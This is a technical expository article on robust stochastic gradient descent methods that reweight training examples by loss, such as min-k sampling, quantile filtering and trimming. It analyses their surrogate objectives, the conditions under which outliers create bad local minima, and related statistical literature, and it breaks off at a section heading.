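# Outliers and the loss landscape of stochastic gradient methods that reweight individual losses

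## Outliers, stochastic gradient descent and weighting by loss

Loss-based reweighting methods modify stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting machine-learning models, so that the current error on each training example determines how often or how heavily they use that example. Most favour examples with small error to make training more robust. Real datasets contain mislabelled, misrecorded and sometimes deliberately planted examples, and a method that mostly ignores badly fitting examples should mostly ignore these. But these methods minimise a different function from the average error over the data. That function can have several minima even where the average error has one, and some of those minima fit the wrong examples.

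### Losses, steps and one bad value

A model has parameters, a list of numbers w that training adjusts, such as the slopes for each input feature in linear regression or the connection weights in a neural network. The loss fᵢ(w) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on training example i, for instance as the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Ordinary training aims to minimise the average loss over all n examples, F(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w). The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of F, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which F increases fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers F.

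Computing that gradient takes a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids the pass by drawing one example i uniformly at random and updating

w ← w − η ∇fᵢ(w),

where the step size η is a small positive number. Every example has the same chance of selection, so the average step is exactly −η∇F(w), and SGD drifts towards a minimiser of F whatever the data behind F happen to be.

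Suppose the model is a single number w that estimates the centre of ten values, with loss (w − xᵢ)² on value xᵢ. Nine of the values run from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, and the tenth is 100. The average loss over the nine alone is smallest at their mean, 0. Including the tenth moves the minimiser to 10, far from all the data, and if the tenth value were 1,000, the minimiser would be 100. The tenth value also has a much larger effect on individual steps. At w = 0 with step size η = 0.1, a step on one of the nine moves w by at most 0.08, while a step on the tenth moves it by 20. Most practical training averages several examples per step, which makes the steps less noisy, but Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) point out in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* that one corrupted gradient can still dominate the whole batch.

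The nine values are clean samples, training examples that follow the pattern to be learned. The tenth is an outlier, an example that departs from that pattern because of error or tampering. The outlier fraction ε is the share of samples that are outliers, here 0.1. The clean optimum w* is the w that minimises the average loss over the clean samples alone, here 0. The goal of robust training is to find w*, or get close to it, without knowing which samples are clean.

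The median of the ten values is 0.05, and it stays there however far out the tenth value goes. Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the fraction of outliers at which a method's error can become arbitrarily large. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (Zuo, 2022) gives the usual finite-sample definition, which is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the n data points with arbitrary values can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean, since one point is enough, and about one half for the median. No sensible method does much better than one half, because once outliers are the majority, nothing in the data identifies them as the outliers.

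### Convexity, and how choosing by loss can destroy it

A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so f(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1−λ)f(v) for all u and v and every λ between 0 and 1. It is strongly convex if it also rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a fixed parabola, so f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v−u) + (μ/2)‖v−u‖² for some μ > 0 and all u and v.

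A stationary point is a w at which the gradient is zero. It may be a local minimum, where no nearby point has a lower value. It may also be a local maximum, or a saddle point, where the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, as x² − y² does at the origin. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the standard result that every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so an algorithm that settles at any stationary point of a convex function has found the lowest possible value. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser. A non-convex function can have stationary points that are not global minima, even in one dimension.

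A weighted average of convex functions with fixed non-negative weights is convex. If all the fᵢ are convex, F is therefore convex even when there are outliers. SGD will find the minimiser, but the outliers put it in the wrong place. Weights that depend on w can make the objective non-convex. For example, suppose two examples have losses w² and (w − 100)², and only the smaller loss is counted at each w. The resulting function has two equally deep minima, at w = 0 and w = 100, with a peak between them at w = 50, even though each loss is convex and has only one minimum.

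### What the outliers may be like

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that contamination can have innocent causes, such as a curator's mistake or a slightly inaccurate model, or malicious ones. Theorems about robust methods differ considerably in the contamination they cover, both in which part of an example can be wrong and in how much the source of the error knows.

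In the mildest case only the labels are wrong, as when a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". If the input features can be wrong too, the data may contain leverage points, which are outliers with features so extreme that the model can fit them closely and give them a small loss. In linear regression, for example, the farther a point's features are from the rest, the more the point can tilt the line.

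Contamination models differ in what the adversary knows. In the classical model, Huber contamination (named after the statistician Peter Huber), each example comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other distribution with probability ε. The adversary chooses that distribution without seeing the clean data, so the outliers are independent draws. Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces any ε fraction of it. Kamath stresses that this adversary can remove points as well as add them, whereas a Huber adversary can only add them. An intermediate adversary sees the sample but can only add to it; *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) identifies this version with what security researchers call data poisoning.

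*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the best achievable error in linear regression depends on these choices. With n samples, p features drawn from a standard Gaussian and noise of size σ, that error is of order σ(√(p/n) + ε) under Huber contamination of features and labels together. More data shrinks only the first term. If only the labels are corrupted, in a way that may depend on the features, the second term improves to ε/√log(nε²/p + e), which goes to zero very slowly as n grows. If the label errors are independent of the features, the estimate can converge to the truth even when outliers make up nearly the whole dataset.

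Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms, which are strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve the middle result's improvement. So in practice, one should expect an error roughly proportional to ε once the corruption can depend on the features.

Work on reweighted SGD often uses no probability model and instead studies where the method ends up on a fixed dataset, part clean and part outliers. Haddock and colleagues assume nothing about how the corruption arose. Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020), in *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, assume a minimum distance between w* and every point that would fit an outlier perfectly, and they explicitly leave the stronger adversary aside.

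### Favouring small losses

Four main methods give small losses more weight. The min-k rule of Shah and colleagues draws k examples at random, computes their current losses and takes an SGD step on the example with the smallest loss. The quantile rule of Haddock and colleagues also draws k examples, but steps on one picked at random from the lowest fraction q of their losses. It reduces to the min-k rule when q = 1/k and to plain SGD when q = 1. Trimming minimises the trimmed loss, which is the total loss over a preset fraction of the examples in the dataset, those with the smallest losses. A bounded loss reshapes each fᵢ to level off for large errors, so a far outlier contributes almost no gradient.

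All four rely on the heuristic that outliers tend to have large losses. This is sound near the clean optimum, where the model fits the clean samples well and fits an example that contradicts their pattern badly. In the ten-value example, the outlier's loss at w = 0 is 10,000, while no clean loss exceeds 0.16.

In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) make the heuristic measurable. They train a model briefly, pair every corrupted example with every clean one, and count how often the corrupted one has the larger loss. They call the corruption loss-aligned if this happens in at least three quarters of the pairs. Random label flips on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 meet this threshold, as do real mistakes by human annotators on CIFAR-10. These results are decent evidence that the heuristic holds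 for label errors on standard images, but they provide little evidence about leverage points and none about outliers that an adversary picks because the model will fit them.

The heuristic can also misclassify difficult but correctly labelled examples as mislabelled, because their losses are large too. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) starts from the problem of telling the two apart.

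The deeper difficulty is that the heuristic concerns losses near w*, but a training method chooses examples by their losses at its current w, which itself depends on the examples it has already favoured. If w is at 100 in the ten-value example, the outlier has loss zero and the nine clean values have losses of about 10,000 each. Near w = 0, the min-k rule with k = 2, drawing with replacement, steps on the outlier only when it draws it twice, which happens in 1% of steps, compared with 10% for plain SGD. At w = 100, it steps on the outlier whenever it draws it at least once, which happens in 19% of steps. Shah and colleagues analyse this situation, starting their method at the point where every outlier has zero loss.

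Haddock and colleagues point out that small losses can be informative well before w is close to its target. In the example, the ranking of losses is right for every w below about 50, which includes the plain-SGD solution at 10 and many much worse starting points. The outcome depends on which side of some boundary training begins on. At the very start, the signal may be weak because an untrained network's losses reflect its random initial parameters as much as the data. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) describes this as a cold-start problem for every method that selects by loss.

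### The opposite preference

Many machine learning methods instead focus on examples with large losses. Hard-example mining trains the model more on the examples it currently gets most wrong. Importance sampling draws examples in proportion to their loss or gradient size, and usually rescales each step to compensate, so the steps have the same average but less noise. On clean data, both are reasonable ways to save computation.

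On contaminated data, these methods sample outliers disproportionately often. Horváth and colleagues prove that when a method samples in proportion to some score, the outliers' share of the draws is ε times the ratio of their mean score to the mean score of the whole dataset. For the ten values at w = 0, with gradient size as the score, that share is 98%. In their experiments with 10% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a network trained on a random quarter of the images reached 81.8% accuracy, while one trained on the quarter with the largest error scores reached 27.5%. In a harsher test, they mislabelled the 25% of examples with the largest gradients. Gradient-based sampling then took 83% of its draws from those examples and ended no better than guessing. Shah and colleagues cite a similar danger in boosting, which trains successive classifiers on the harder samples, as one reason to choose the lowest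 loss.

### From Huber to stochastic gradients

Statistical work on outliers is much older than SGD for neural networks. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), Huber studied normal data with a contaminated fraction and found that the most robust estimators were intermediate between the mean and the median. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It is convex, and it limits the influence of a distant value without reducing it to zero. Davies and Gather, in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis.

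Outliers proved harder to handle in regression than in finding a centre. Minimising the sum of absolute errors generalises the median but does not inherit its breakdown point of one half. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, explains that the method protects against outlying labels but not outlying features, so a single leverage point can ruin the fit, as it can with least squares. Rousseeuw instead proposed minimising the median of the squared errors, which for a single feature amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half the data. The companion proposal, least trimmed squares, minimises the sum of the h smallest squared errors, with h at least half of n. Zuo gives its breakdown point, for the best choice of h, as (⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1)/n, which approaches one half in large samples.

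That figure applies to the global minimum of a non-convex function, which is hard to find. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, note that the problem is NP-hard, that the fast algorithms in common use are not guaranteed to solve it, and that a local solution may have none of the estimator's good properties. Their exact solver gets within 1% of the optimum in a minute on 5,000 samples with 20 features. This is a large advance for small regressions, but such problems are far smaller than a neural network.

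Machine learning researchers adopted the trimming idea in a form that requires less computation. Haddock and colleagues trace this work from TORRENT, a 2015 algorithm that alternates between keeping the best-fitting points and refitting to them, through a 2019 generalisation to arbitrary losses, to the min-k rule, which compares a few sampled points instead of sorting the whole dataset. Their quantile rule also builds on numerical linear algebra, where solvers that process one equation at a time already skipped equations with suspiciously large errors.

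## The objective that loss-based sampling minimises

The min-k rule is the easiest of these methods to analyse exactly, because an example's chance of selection depends only on where its loss ranks among the n losses. These selection probabilities determine the surrogate objective, the function whose gradient equals the rule's average step. Shah and colleagues define the surrogate only through that gradient, and remark that one could recover the function itself if needed. Both the function and a test for local minima follow from their definitions in a few lines, and the test applies to any method with decreasing rank weights.

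### One step of the min-k rule

The rule updates the parameters by w ← w − η∇fᵢ(w), where i is the example with the smallest loss at w among k drawn uniformly at random. Each step requires k loss evaluations but only one gradient. When k = 1, the rule is plain SGD.

Sort all n losses at w from smallest to largest, f₍₁₎(w) ≤ f₍₂₎(w) ≤ … ≤ f₍ₙ₎(w), and give the example in position r the loss rank r. The rule steps on this example when the best-ranked of the k draws has rank exactly r. If the draws are with replacement, all k of them have rank r or worse with probability ((n − r + 1)/n)ᵏ, because n − r + 1 examples qualify. All of them have rank r + 1 or worse with probability ((n − r)/n)ᵏ. Subtracting gives

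pᵣ = ((n − r + 1)ᵏ − (n − r)ᵏ) / nᵏ.

For five examples the probabilities are:

| Loss rank r | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest loss) | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.056 |
| 5 (largest loss) | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

For any k ≥ 2, the probabilities fall strictly with rank, because the gaps between successive k-th powers shrink as the numbers get smaller. The probabilities depend only on n and k, so moving w changes which example has which rank but not the probability assigned to each rank.

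If the k draws are without replacement, the other k − 1 draws must all come from the n − r examples with larger losses, so the probability is C(n−r, k−1)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 5 and k = 2, this gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The k − 1 worst-fitting examples have no influence, whereas with replacement even the worst one has probability 1/nᵏ of being chosen. Shah and colleagues sample with replacement and note that this choice does not change their main results.

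### The surrogate as a lower envelope

The average step of the rule is −η Σ pᵣ∇f₍ᵣ₎(w). Where no two losses tie, a small enough change in w leaves the ranking alone, so this is −η times the gradient of

F̃(w) = p₁f₍₁₎(w) + p₂f₍₂₎(w) + … + pₙf₍ₙ₎(w).

F̃ is continuous everywhere, because the sorted losses vary continuously even when two examples swap ranks. It also equals the expected smallest loss among k random draws, so it never exceeds the ordinary average loss F(w). This expectation is an average of pointwise minima of convex functions, and *Global and local approaches for the minimization of a sum* (2025) treats the general problem of minimising such averages.

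Now suppose each example has a fixed weight. Let π be any ordering of the examples, whether or not it sorts them by loss, and let F_π(w) = p₁f_π(1)(w) + … + pₙf_π(n)(w), so that the example in place r always has weight pᵣ. Because the weights do not depend on w, F_π is convex whenever the individual losses are.

F̃(w) is the smallest of all the F_π(w). This is the rearrangement inequality, and the proof is an exchange. Suppose that at some w the larger of two weights, a > b, sits on the larger of two losses, x > y. Exchanging the weights changes the sum by (a − b)(y − x), which is negative. Repeating such exchanges until none remains puts the largest weight on the smallest loss, the next largest on the next smallest, and so on, which is exactly F̃(w). Hence

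F̃(w) = min over all orderings π of F_π(w).

Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization*, rely on the same inequality for general decreasing weights. F̃ is the lower envelope of n! convex functions, called its pieces, so its graph follows whichever piece is lowest at each w. Van Dessel and Glineur (2024), in *Global minimization of a minimum of a finite collection of functions*, point out that when the pieces are convex, taking the minimum is the only source of non-convexity.

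For the same two losses, w² and (w − 100)², the min-k rule with k = 2 gives the smaller loss a weight of 3/4 and the larger a weight of 1/4. For w < 50, the surrogate is ¾w² + ¼(w − 100)², which has a minimum of 1,875 at w = 25. For w > 50 it is the mirror image, with the same minimum value at w = 75. Between the two minima it rises to 2,500 at w = 50. When only the smaller loss counted, the minima were at 0 and 100. Giving the larger loss a quarter of the weight moves each minimum a quarter of the way towards the other.

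### A test for local minima

A piece F_π is active at w if F_π(w) = F̃(w), which means that π lists the examples in order of their losses at w. If the losses are convex, a point is a local minimum of the surrogate exactly when it minimises every piece active there.

To see that a local minimum must do so, let w₀ be one and let F_π be active at w₀. For every w close to w₀,

F_π(w) ≥ F̃(w) ≥ F̃(w₀) = F_π(w₀).

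So w₀ is a local minimum of F_π, and since F_π is convex, it is a global one. For the converse, there are finitely many pieces and all are continuous, so a piece strictly above the envelope at w₀ stays above it in some neighbourhood. Only the active pieces therefore determine F̃ near w₀. If w₀ minimises all of them, none falls below F̃(w₀), so w₀ is a local minimum of F̃. Van Dessel and Glineur prove both the neighbourhood property and a sufficient condition of this kind for general collections of convex pieces.

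For differentiable convex losses, every stationary point of the surrogate is a local minimum. If the surrogate has zero gradient at w₀, then so does every active piece, because it touches the surrogate from above. Each active piece is convex, so w₀ minimises it. The surrogate therefore has no smooth peaks or saddle points at which the average step could vanish.

A bad local minimum is one at which the outliers hold the smallest losses. To look for one, take an ordering that lists all the outliers before all the clean samples and minimise its piece, which is an ordinary convex problem with fixed weights. Then sort the losses at the minimiser. If they come out in the assumed order, the point is a bad local minimum. If they do not, the minimiser lies in a region where some other piece is lower, and no bad minimum with that ordering exists. A bad local minimum therefore exists exactly when, for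 some outlier-first ordering, the minimiser of its piece lies in the region where that ordering holds. (This assumes that each piece has a single minimiser and that it does not land exactly on a tie.)

Testing one ordering takes little computation, but testing them all is infeasible because even twenty examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The test is mainly useful for theory, where one can use symmetry or a bound on the losses to deal with many orderings at once. In practice, one can only check whether the point that training reached is a local minimum, and cannot tell whether it is a bad one without knowing which examples are outliers.

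### Why ties make ridges

Suppose two examples i and j have equal losses at w and occupy neighbouring ranks r and r + 1. Two orderings are active, one with i first and one with j first. The gradients of the corresponding pieces differ by (pᵣ − pᵣ₊₁)(∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fⱼ(w)). Both gradients must be zero at a local minimum, which requires ∇fᵢ(w) = ∇fⱼ(w) because pᵣ > pᵣ₊₁. So w cannot be a local minimum if the two losses cross at different slopes.

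The surrogate has a ridge at such a crossing, because it follows the lower of two surfaces on each side. In the two-loss example, the active pieces at w = 50 have slopes 50 and −50. If the method breaks ties by a coin flip, its average step there is zero, but after the slightest move to either side, w drifts farther in that direction. In higher dimensions, a ridge can also slope along its length, so w can move down the ridge for a while before dropping off to one side.

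Definitions of stationarity for functions with kinks can obscure this. Frank Clarke's definition, a common one, counts a point as stationary if some weighted average of the gradients arbitrarily close to it is zero, so w = 50 is stationary. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which a Clarke-stationary point is the function's global maximum. When the objective is a lower envelope, a theorem that a method converges to Clarke-stationary points is therefore weaker than it may sound.

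### When every example agrees

Shah and colleagues first analyse data with no outliers and no noise, where w* minimises every individual loss. In linear regression, this means every label lies exactly on the true line or plane. Plain SGD also converges to w* on such data, so they present this case as a sanity check. The check is still useful because the surrogate can be non-convex even here.

Two parameters are enough to show this. Let w = (u, v), with losses u² and v², both zero at w* = (0, 0), and let k = 2. The surrogate is ¾·1 + ¼·9 = 3 at (3, 1) and also 3 at (1, 3), but it is 4 at their midpoint (2, 2), which lies on a ridge along the diagonal u = v.

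Their Theorem 1 says that the average step is nevertheless zero only at w*. It has three assumptions:

- Each loss is convex, with a gradient that changes at a bounded rate as w moves.
- The sum of the losses over any n − k examples is strongly convex.
- All the losses have the same minimum value.

The envelope form gives a short proof. Every loss has its minimum at w*, so every weighted sum of the losses does too, and w* minimises every piece. The weights are all positive, so each piece is a positive multiple of the total loss, which is strongly convex, plus a convex remainder. It follows that for some λ > 0, every piece and every w satisfy

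∇F_π(w)·(w − w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖².

So at any w other than w*, a small step against the gradient of any active piece brings w closer to w*. The same holds for every weighted average of those gradients, so they cannot cancel, even on a ridge. At (2, 2) in the example, the two active gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and a small step against either one brings w closer to the origin. The gradients did cancel at w = 50 in the two-loss example, because those losses have different minimisers.

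Strong convexity of the total loss is enough when sampling with replacement. The condition on subsets is for sampling without replacement, where the k − 1 largest losses drop out at every step and the rest must still determine w. The proof never uses the assumption that all the losses have the same minimum value. That assumption matters when no single w minimises every loss, because ranking examples by loss must then rank them by how well the model fits them. Without it, a perfectly fitted example with a minimum loss of 5 would rank behind a badly fitted one with a loss of 4.

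Shah and colleagues interpret the inequality to mean that the surrogate is convex along the line from any w to w*. This is true for squared losses in linear regression, whose ranking stays the same along such a line, but not for convex losses in general. If one loss grows quadratically and another only linearly beyond some distance, the two can cross along the line, and the surrogate's slope drops at the crossing. The theorem still holds because it only requires the surrogate to keep decreasing all the way to w*.

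The rule's selectivity slows convergence, even on perfect data. The proof guarantees a pull towards w* in proportion to the smallest weight, which is 1/nᵏ instead of the 1/n of plain SGD. With 1,000 examples and k = 2, that is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. This bound is pessimistic, but the rule is still slower because it prefers examples that the model already fits, and training on these improves the model little. Shah and colleagues still obtain linear convergence, meaning that the expected squared error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, but they note that the factor may be worse than for SGD.

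### Noise alone creates extra minima

The "no noise" condition is essential. Consider the nine clean values from earlier, −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, with squared loss, k = 2 and no outlier. From the nearest value to the farthest, the weights are 17/81, 15/81, 13/81 and so on down to 1/81. Each piece is minimised at the weighted mean of the values, using that piece's weights.

For w between 0 and 0.05, the values in order of distance are 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and so on, and their weighted mean is 2/81, or about 0.025. This lies inside the interval, so it is a local minimum. Between 0.05 and 0.1 the order changes and the weighted mean is about 0.064, which also lies inside its interval and is a second minimum. For larger w, the weighted mean is always below the interval that produced it, so there are no more positive minima. By symmetry, −0.025 and −0.064 are also minima, for a total of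 four. The clean optimum, 0, is a local maximum, because the losses for −0.1 and 0.1 are equal there but have different slopes.

These minima do little harm. All four are within 0.065 of w*, and the ridges between them are less than 0.001 high, so a single step at a step size of 0.1 can carry w across. But Theorem 1 fails as soon as the examples' losses are minimised at slightly different points, and several local minima are not in themselves evidence of outliers. A minimum far from w* is more serious, and it requires a group of examples whose losses are minimised close to one another but away from the rest. Shah and colleagues leave the worst case with noise as an open problem, with or without outliers.

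### Other objectives that weight by rank

An L-statistic is a weighted sum of sorted values, such as the median or the trimmed mean. Maurer and colleagues use L-statistics of the losses as training objectives, with weights proportional to W(r/n) for some non-increasing function W. For large datasets, the min-k surrogate is the case W(t) = k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹.

Their robustness theorem gives two restrictive conditions under which the minimiser of such an objective does nearly as well on the uncontaminated distribution as a good reference model. The first is that W must be exactly zero beyond some rank, which the min-k weights never are when sampling with replacement. The second is that no model that does badly on clean data may fit a large part of the contaminated data closely, which excludes a tight cluster of outliers. The theorem also concerns the global minimum, or points with nearly as low a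 value. Maurer and colleagues prove that finding the global minimum is NP-hard even for locating a single centre with all-or-nothing weights, although taking the mean solves the ordinary version of that problem.

The practical algorithm alternates between lowering the weighted loss with the current ordering held fixed and sorting the examples again. Neither step can raise the objective (for sorting, this follows from the rearrangement inequality), but the algorithm can stop at a poor local minimum. On clothing images of which half were outliers, its version of k-means clustering did better than the standard one over a wide range of cut-offs. This is good evidence that the objective is useful, but because each run used 30 random starts, it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm would find a good minimum from a single start.

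Trimming to the h smallest losses is the case of 0/1 weights. The order within the kept group then makes no difference, so the pieces correspond to subsets of h examples, and ridges form only where an example inside the group ties with one outside it. The min-k surrogate turns out to be a blend of trimmed losses. If B_h is the sum of the h smallest losses, then for n = 5 and k = 2

F̃ = 0.08(B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄) + 0.04B₅.

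In general the coefficient of B_h is p_h − p_h₊₁, with pₙ₊₁ = 0. With the min-k rule, the user therefore doesn't have to choose how many examples to trim, but the objective always includes some of B₅, the total loss including every outlier. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, put min-k sampling and trimmed squares in one family, the "average bottom-k" losses. Both methods favour small losses, but this grouping doesn't reflect that min-k sampling uses graded weights while trimmed squares uses a cut-off.

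One can also trim the losses at both ends. In *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) sort the losses from largest to smallest and add up those in places m + 1 to k, where k is now a rank and not a number of draws. The average, the maximum, the median and the trimmed loss are all special cases. The sums of the k largest and the m largest losses are both convex, so this objective is a difference of two convex functions. One algorithm for this structure repeatedly replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current parameters and solves the resulting convex problem. The objective never increases, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a critical point. Hu and colleagues say that their loss can completely eliminate the influence of outliers when their proportion is known. That is true at parameters where the outliers have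 the m largest losses, but at parameters that fit the outliers, the same rule discards clean samples.

When weights increase with loss, the exchange argument runs in reverse, and putting the largest weight on the largest loss gives the maximum over all orderings. If the individual losses are convex, so is this maximum, and the objective has no bad local minima whatever the data. Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, draw a batch of examples and take a gradient step on the average of its q largest losses. They derive the resulting rank weights and prove convergence to a global optimum for convex losses with bounded slopes. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures*, study the whole family of such objectives and stress that convexity "crucially relies" on weights that never decrease with loss. One member is the extremile, which is the expected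 largest loss among a fixed number of draws, where the min-k surrogate uses the expected smallest.

These objectives suit someone who fears rare but serious errors, and *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) describes them as risk-averse. *OrderDP* (2026) applies the same theory of rank-weighted losses to data pruning, which saves computation by skipping some examples during training. On contaminated data, however, weights that increase with the loss have the same weakness as hard-example mining. Kawaguchi and Lu say that the small groups of points their method emphasises are informative only when those points are not outliers or noise.

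Only equal weights neither increase nor decrease with rank, so a method that gains robustness purely by weighting losses according to rank cannot keep the plain average's guarantee of convexity.

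## How a cluster of outliers creates a second minimum

When all the outliers agree on one wrong answer, simple arithmetic settles whether a bad local minimum exists.

### Two centres on a line

Let the model be a single number w. Every clean sample has loss w², so w* = 0, and every outlier has loss (w − 1)². When w < 1/2, clean samples have smaller losses than outliers, so the min-k rule selects an outlier only if all k draws are outliers, which has probability εᵏ. When w > 1/2, outliers have the smaller losses, so the rule selects an outlier if at least one draw is an outlier, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

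Wherever the outlier probability has a constant value P, the surrogate is (1 − P)w² + P(w − 1)², a parabola with its minimum at w = P. The two possible values of P, εᵏ and 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, are therefore the two candidate minima. By the envelope test, a candidate is a minimum only if it lies in the region of w where P has that value. So there is a minimum at εᵏ if εᵏ < 1/2, and a bad minimum at 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ if 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ > 1/2.

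| k | Left candidate, ε = 0.2 | Right candidate, ε = 0.2 | Left candidate, ε = 0.3 | Right candidate, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain SGD) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.09 | **0.51** |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.027 | **0.657** |
| 4 | 0.0016 | **0.590** | 0.0081 | **0.760** |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | **0.893** | 0.000006 | **0.972** |

The bold entries are bad minima. With 20% outliers, k = 2 and k = 3 have only the good minimum, at w = 0.04 and w = 0.008 respectively, while plain SGD ends at 0.2. Even a run that starts at w = 1, where every outlier fits perfectly, reaches the good minimum. With k = 3, the average step from there moves w towards 0.488. Once w crosses 1/2, the inliers have lower losses than the outliers, and w continues to 0.008. With k = 4, the average step moves w towards 0.59, so w never reaches 1/2. With 30% outliers, there is already a bad minimum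 at k = 2.

A bad minimum exists when the outlier fraction ε exceeds 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is 0.293 for k = 2, 0.206 for k = 3, 0.159 for k = 4 and 0.067 for k = 10. For large k the threshold is about 0.69/k, so a bad minimum exists with 1% outliers once k reaches 69. In the earlier example of nine values near 0 and one at 100, ε is 0.1. With k = 2, a run from w = 100 moves towards about 19, crosses the ridge near 50 and ends close to 0. A bad minimum first appears in this example at k = 7, where it lies at about 52.

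The bad minimum is shallow when it first appears. The surrogate has height 1/4 at the ridge, and the minimum at P is lower by (P − 1/2)². For ε = 0.2, that depth is 0.008 at k = 4 and 0.154 at k = 10, compared with about 0.25 for the good minimum in both cases. A larger k makes the bad minimum deeper and harder to leave, but the ridge between the two regions stays at 1/2 whatever ε and k are.

### Steep and flat outliers

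Now give the two groups different curvatures, with loss aw² for each clean sample and b(w − 1)² for each outlier. The losses tie where √a·w = √b·(1 − w), that is, where w/(1 − w) = √(b/a). With outlier probability P, the weighted loss has zero gradient where (1 − P)aw = Pb(1 − w), that is, where w/(1 − w) = (P/(1 − P))·(b/a). The bad candidate lies on the outliers' side of the tie if the second ratio is the larger one. There is therefore no bad minimum exactly when

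1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ < 1 / (1 + √(b/a)),

leaving aside the case of equality. Steeper outliers pull harder, in proportion to b/a, but their losses also grow faster as w moves away from them, which shifts the tie towards them by a factor of √(b/a). The pull wins, but only by the square root.

This matters for leverage points. In regression through the origin, the loss (y − xw)² has curvature proportional to x², so √(b/a) is the ratio of the feature sizes. If the outliers' features are ten times those of the clean samples, the limit on the outlier probability is 1/11, and with k = 2 a bad minimum appears once ε exceeds 0.047. The same condition applies to the left candidate, with εᵏ in place of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In this example, the left candidate stops being a minimum once ε² exceeds 1/11, or ε exceeds about 0.30, which leaves only the bad minimum. With equal curvature, this would take an outlier fraction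 of 0.71.

Shah and colleagues analyse a more general version in which all clean samples share one centre and all outliers share another, but every example has its own curvature. Their sufficient condition for avoiding bad minima, Condition 1, is

P̂ < 1 / (1 + κ√κ),

where κ is the curvature ratio, the largest individual curvature divided by the smallest over all the examples. P̂ is the largest total probability that the rule can ever give the outliers, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. When all the curvatures are equal, κ = 1 and the condition gives the exact limit of 1/2. Otherwise it is much stricter than the two-group formula, as the largest permitted outlier fractions for k = 2 show:

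| κ | Exact limit on ε, all outliers κ times steeper than clean samples | Limit on ε from Condition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.0005 |

Shah and colleagues argue for the condition by starting at the outliers' centre, ruling out a minimum before the first point where a clean loss and an outlier loss cross, and repeating the argument from crossing to crossing. A direct proof is shorter and also shows where the strictness comes from. At any stationary point, w/(1 − w) equals the outliers' probability-weighted curvature divided by that of the clean samples. Curvatures differ by at most a factor of κ, so this ratio is at most κP̂/(1 − P̂), which is less than 1/√κ under Condition 1. Then √κ·w < 1 − w, so at every stationary point each clean sample has a smaller loss than each outlier, even when comparing the steepest clean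 sample with the flattest outlier.

The proof assumes that the outliers are steep when it bounds their pull and flat when it locates the tie. In the two-group case, the same curvature enters both calculations and partly cancels. No dataset with κ > 1 can have both worst cases at once, because steep outliers have large losses near a tie with a flat outlier and so don't receive the high probabilities that the bound assumes. Condition 1 does provide some generality, since it also excludes minima at which only some of the outliers rank ahead of only some of the clean samples.

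Shah and colleagues conclude that the rule tolerates fewer outliers when κ is larger, which is true of their guarantee and of the landscape when the outliers are steep. It is not true of the landscape when the outliers are flat. If they are four times flatter than the clean samples, the exact limit on ε for k = 2 rises to 0.42.

### Regression with ordinary features

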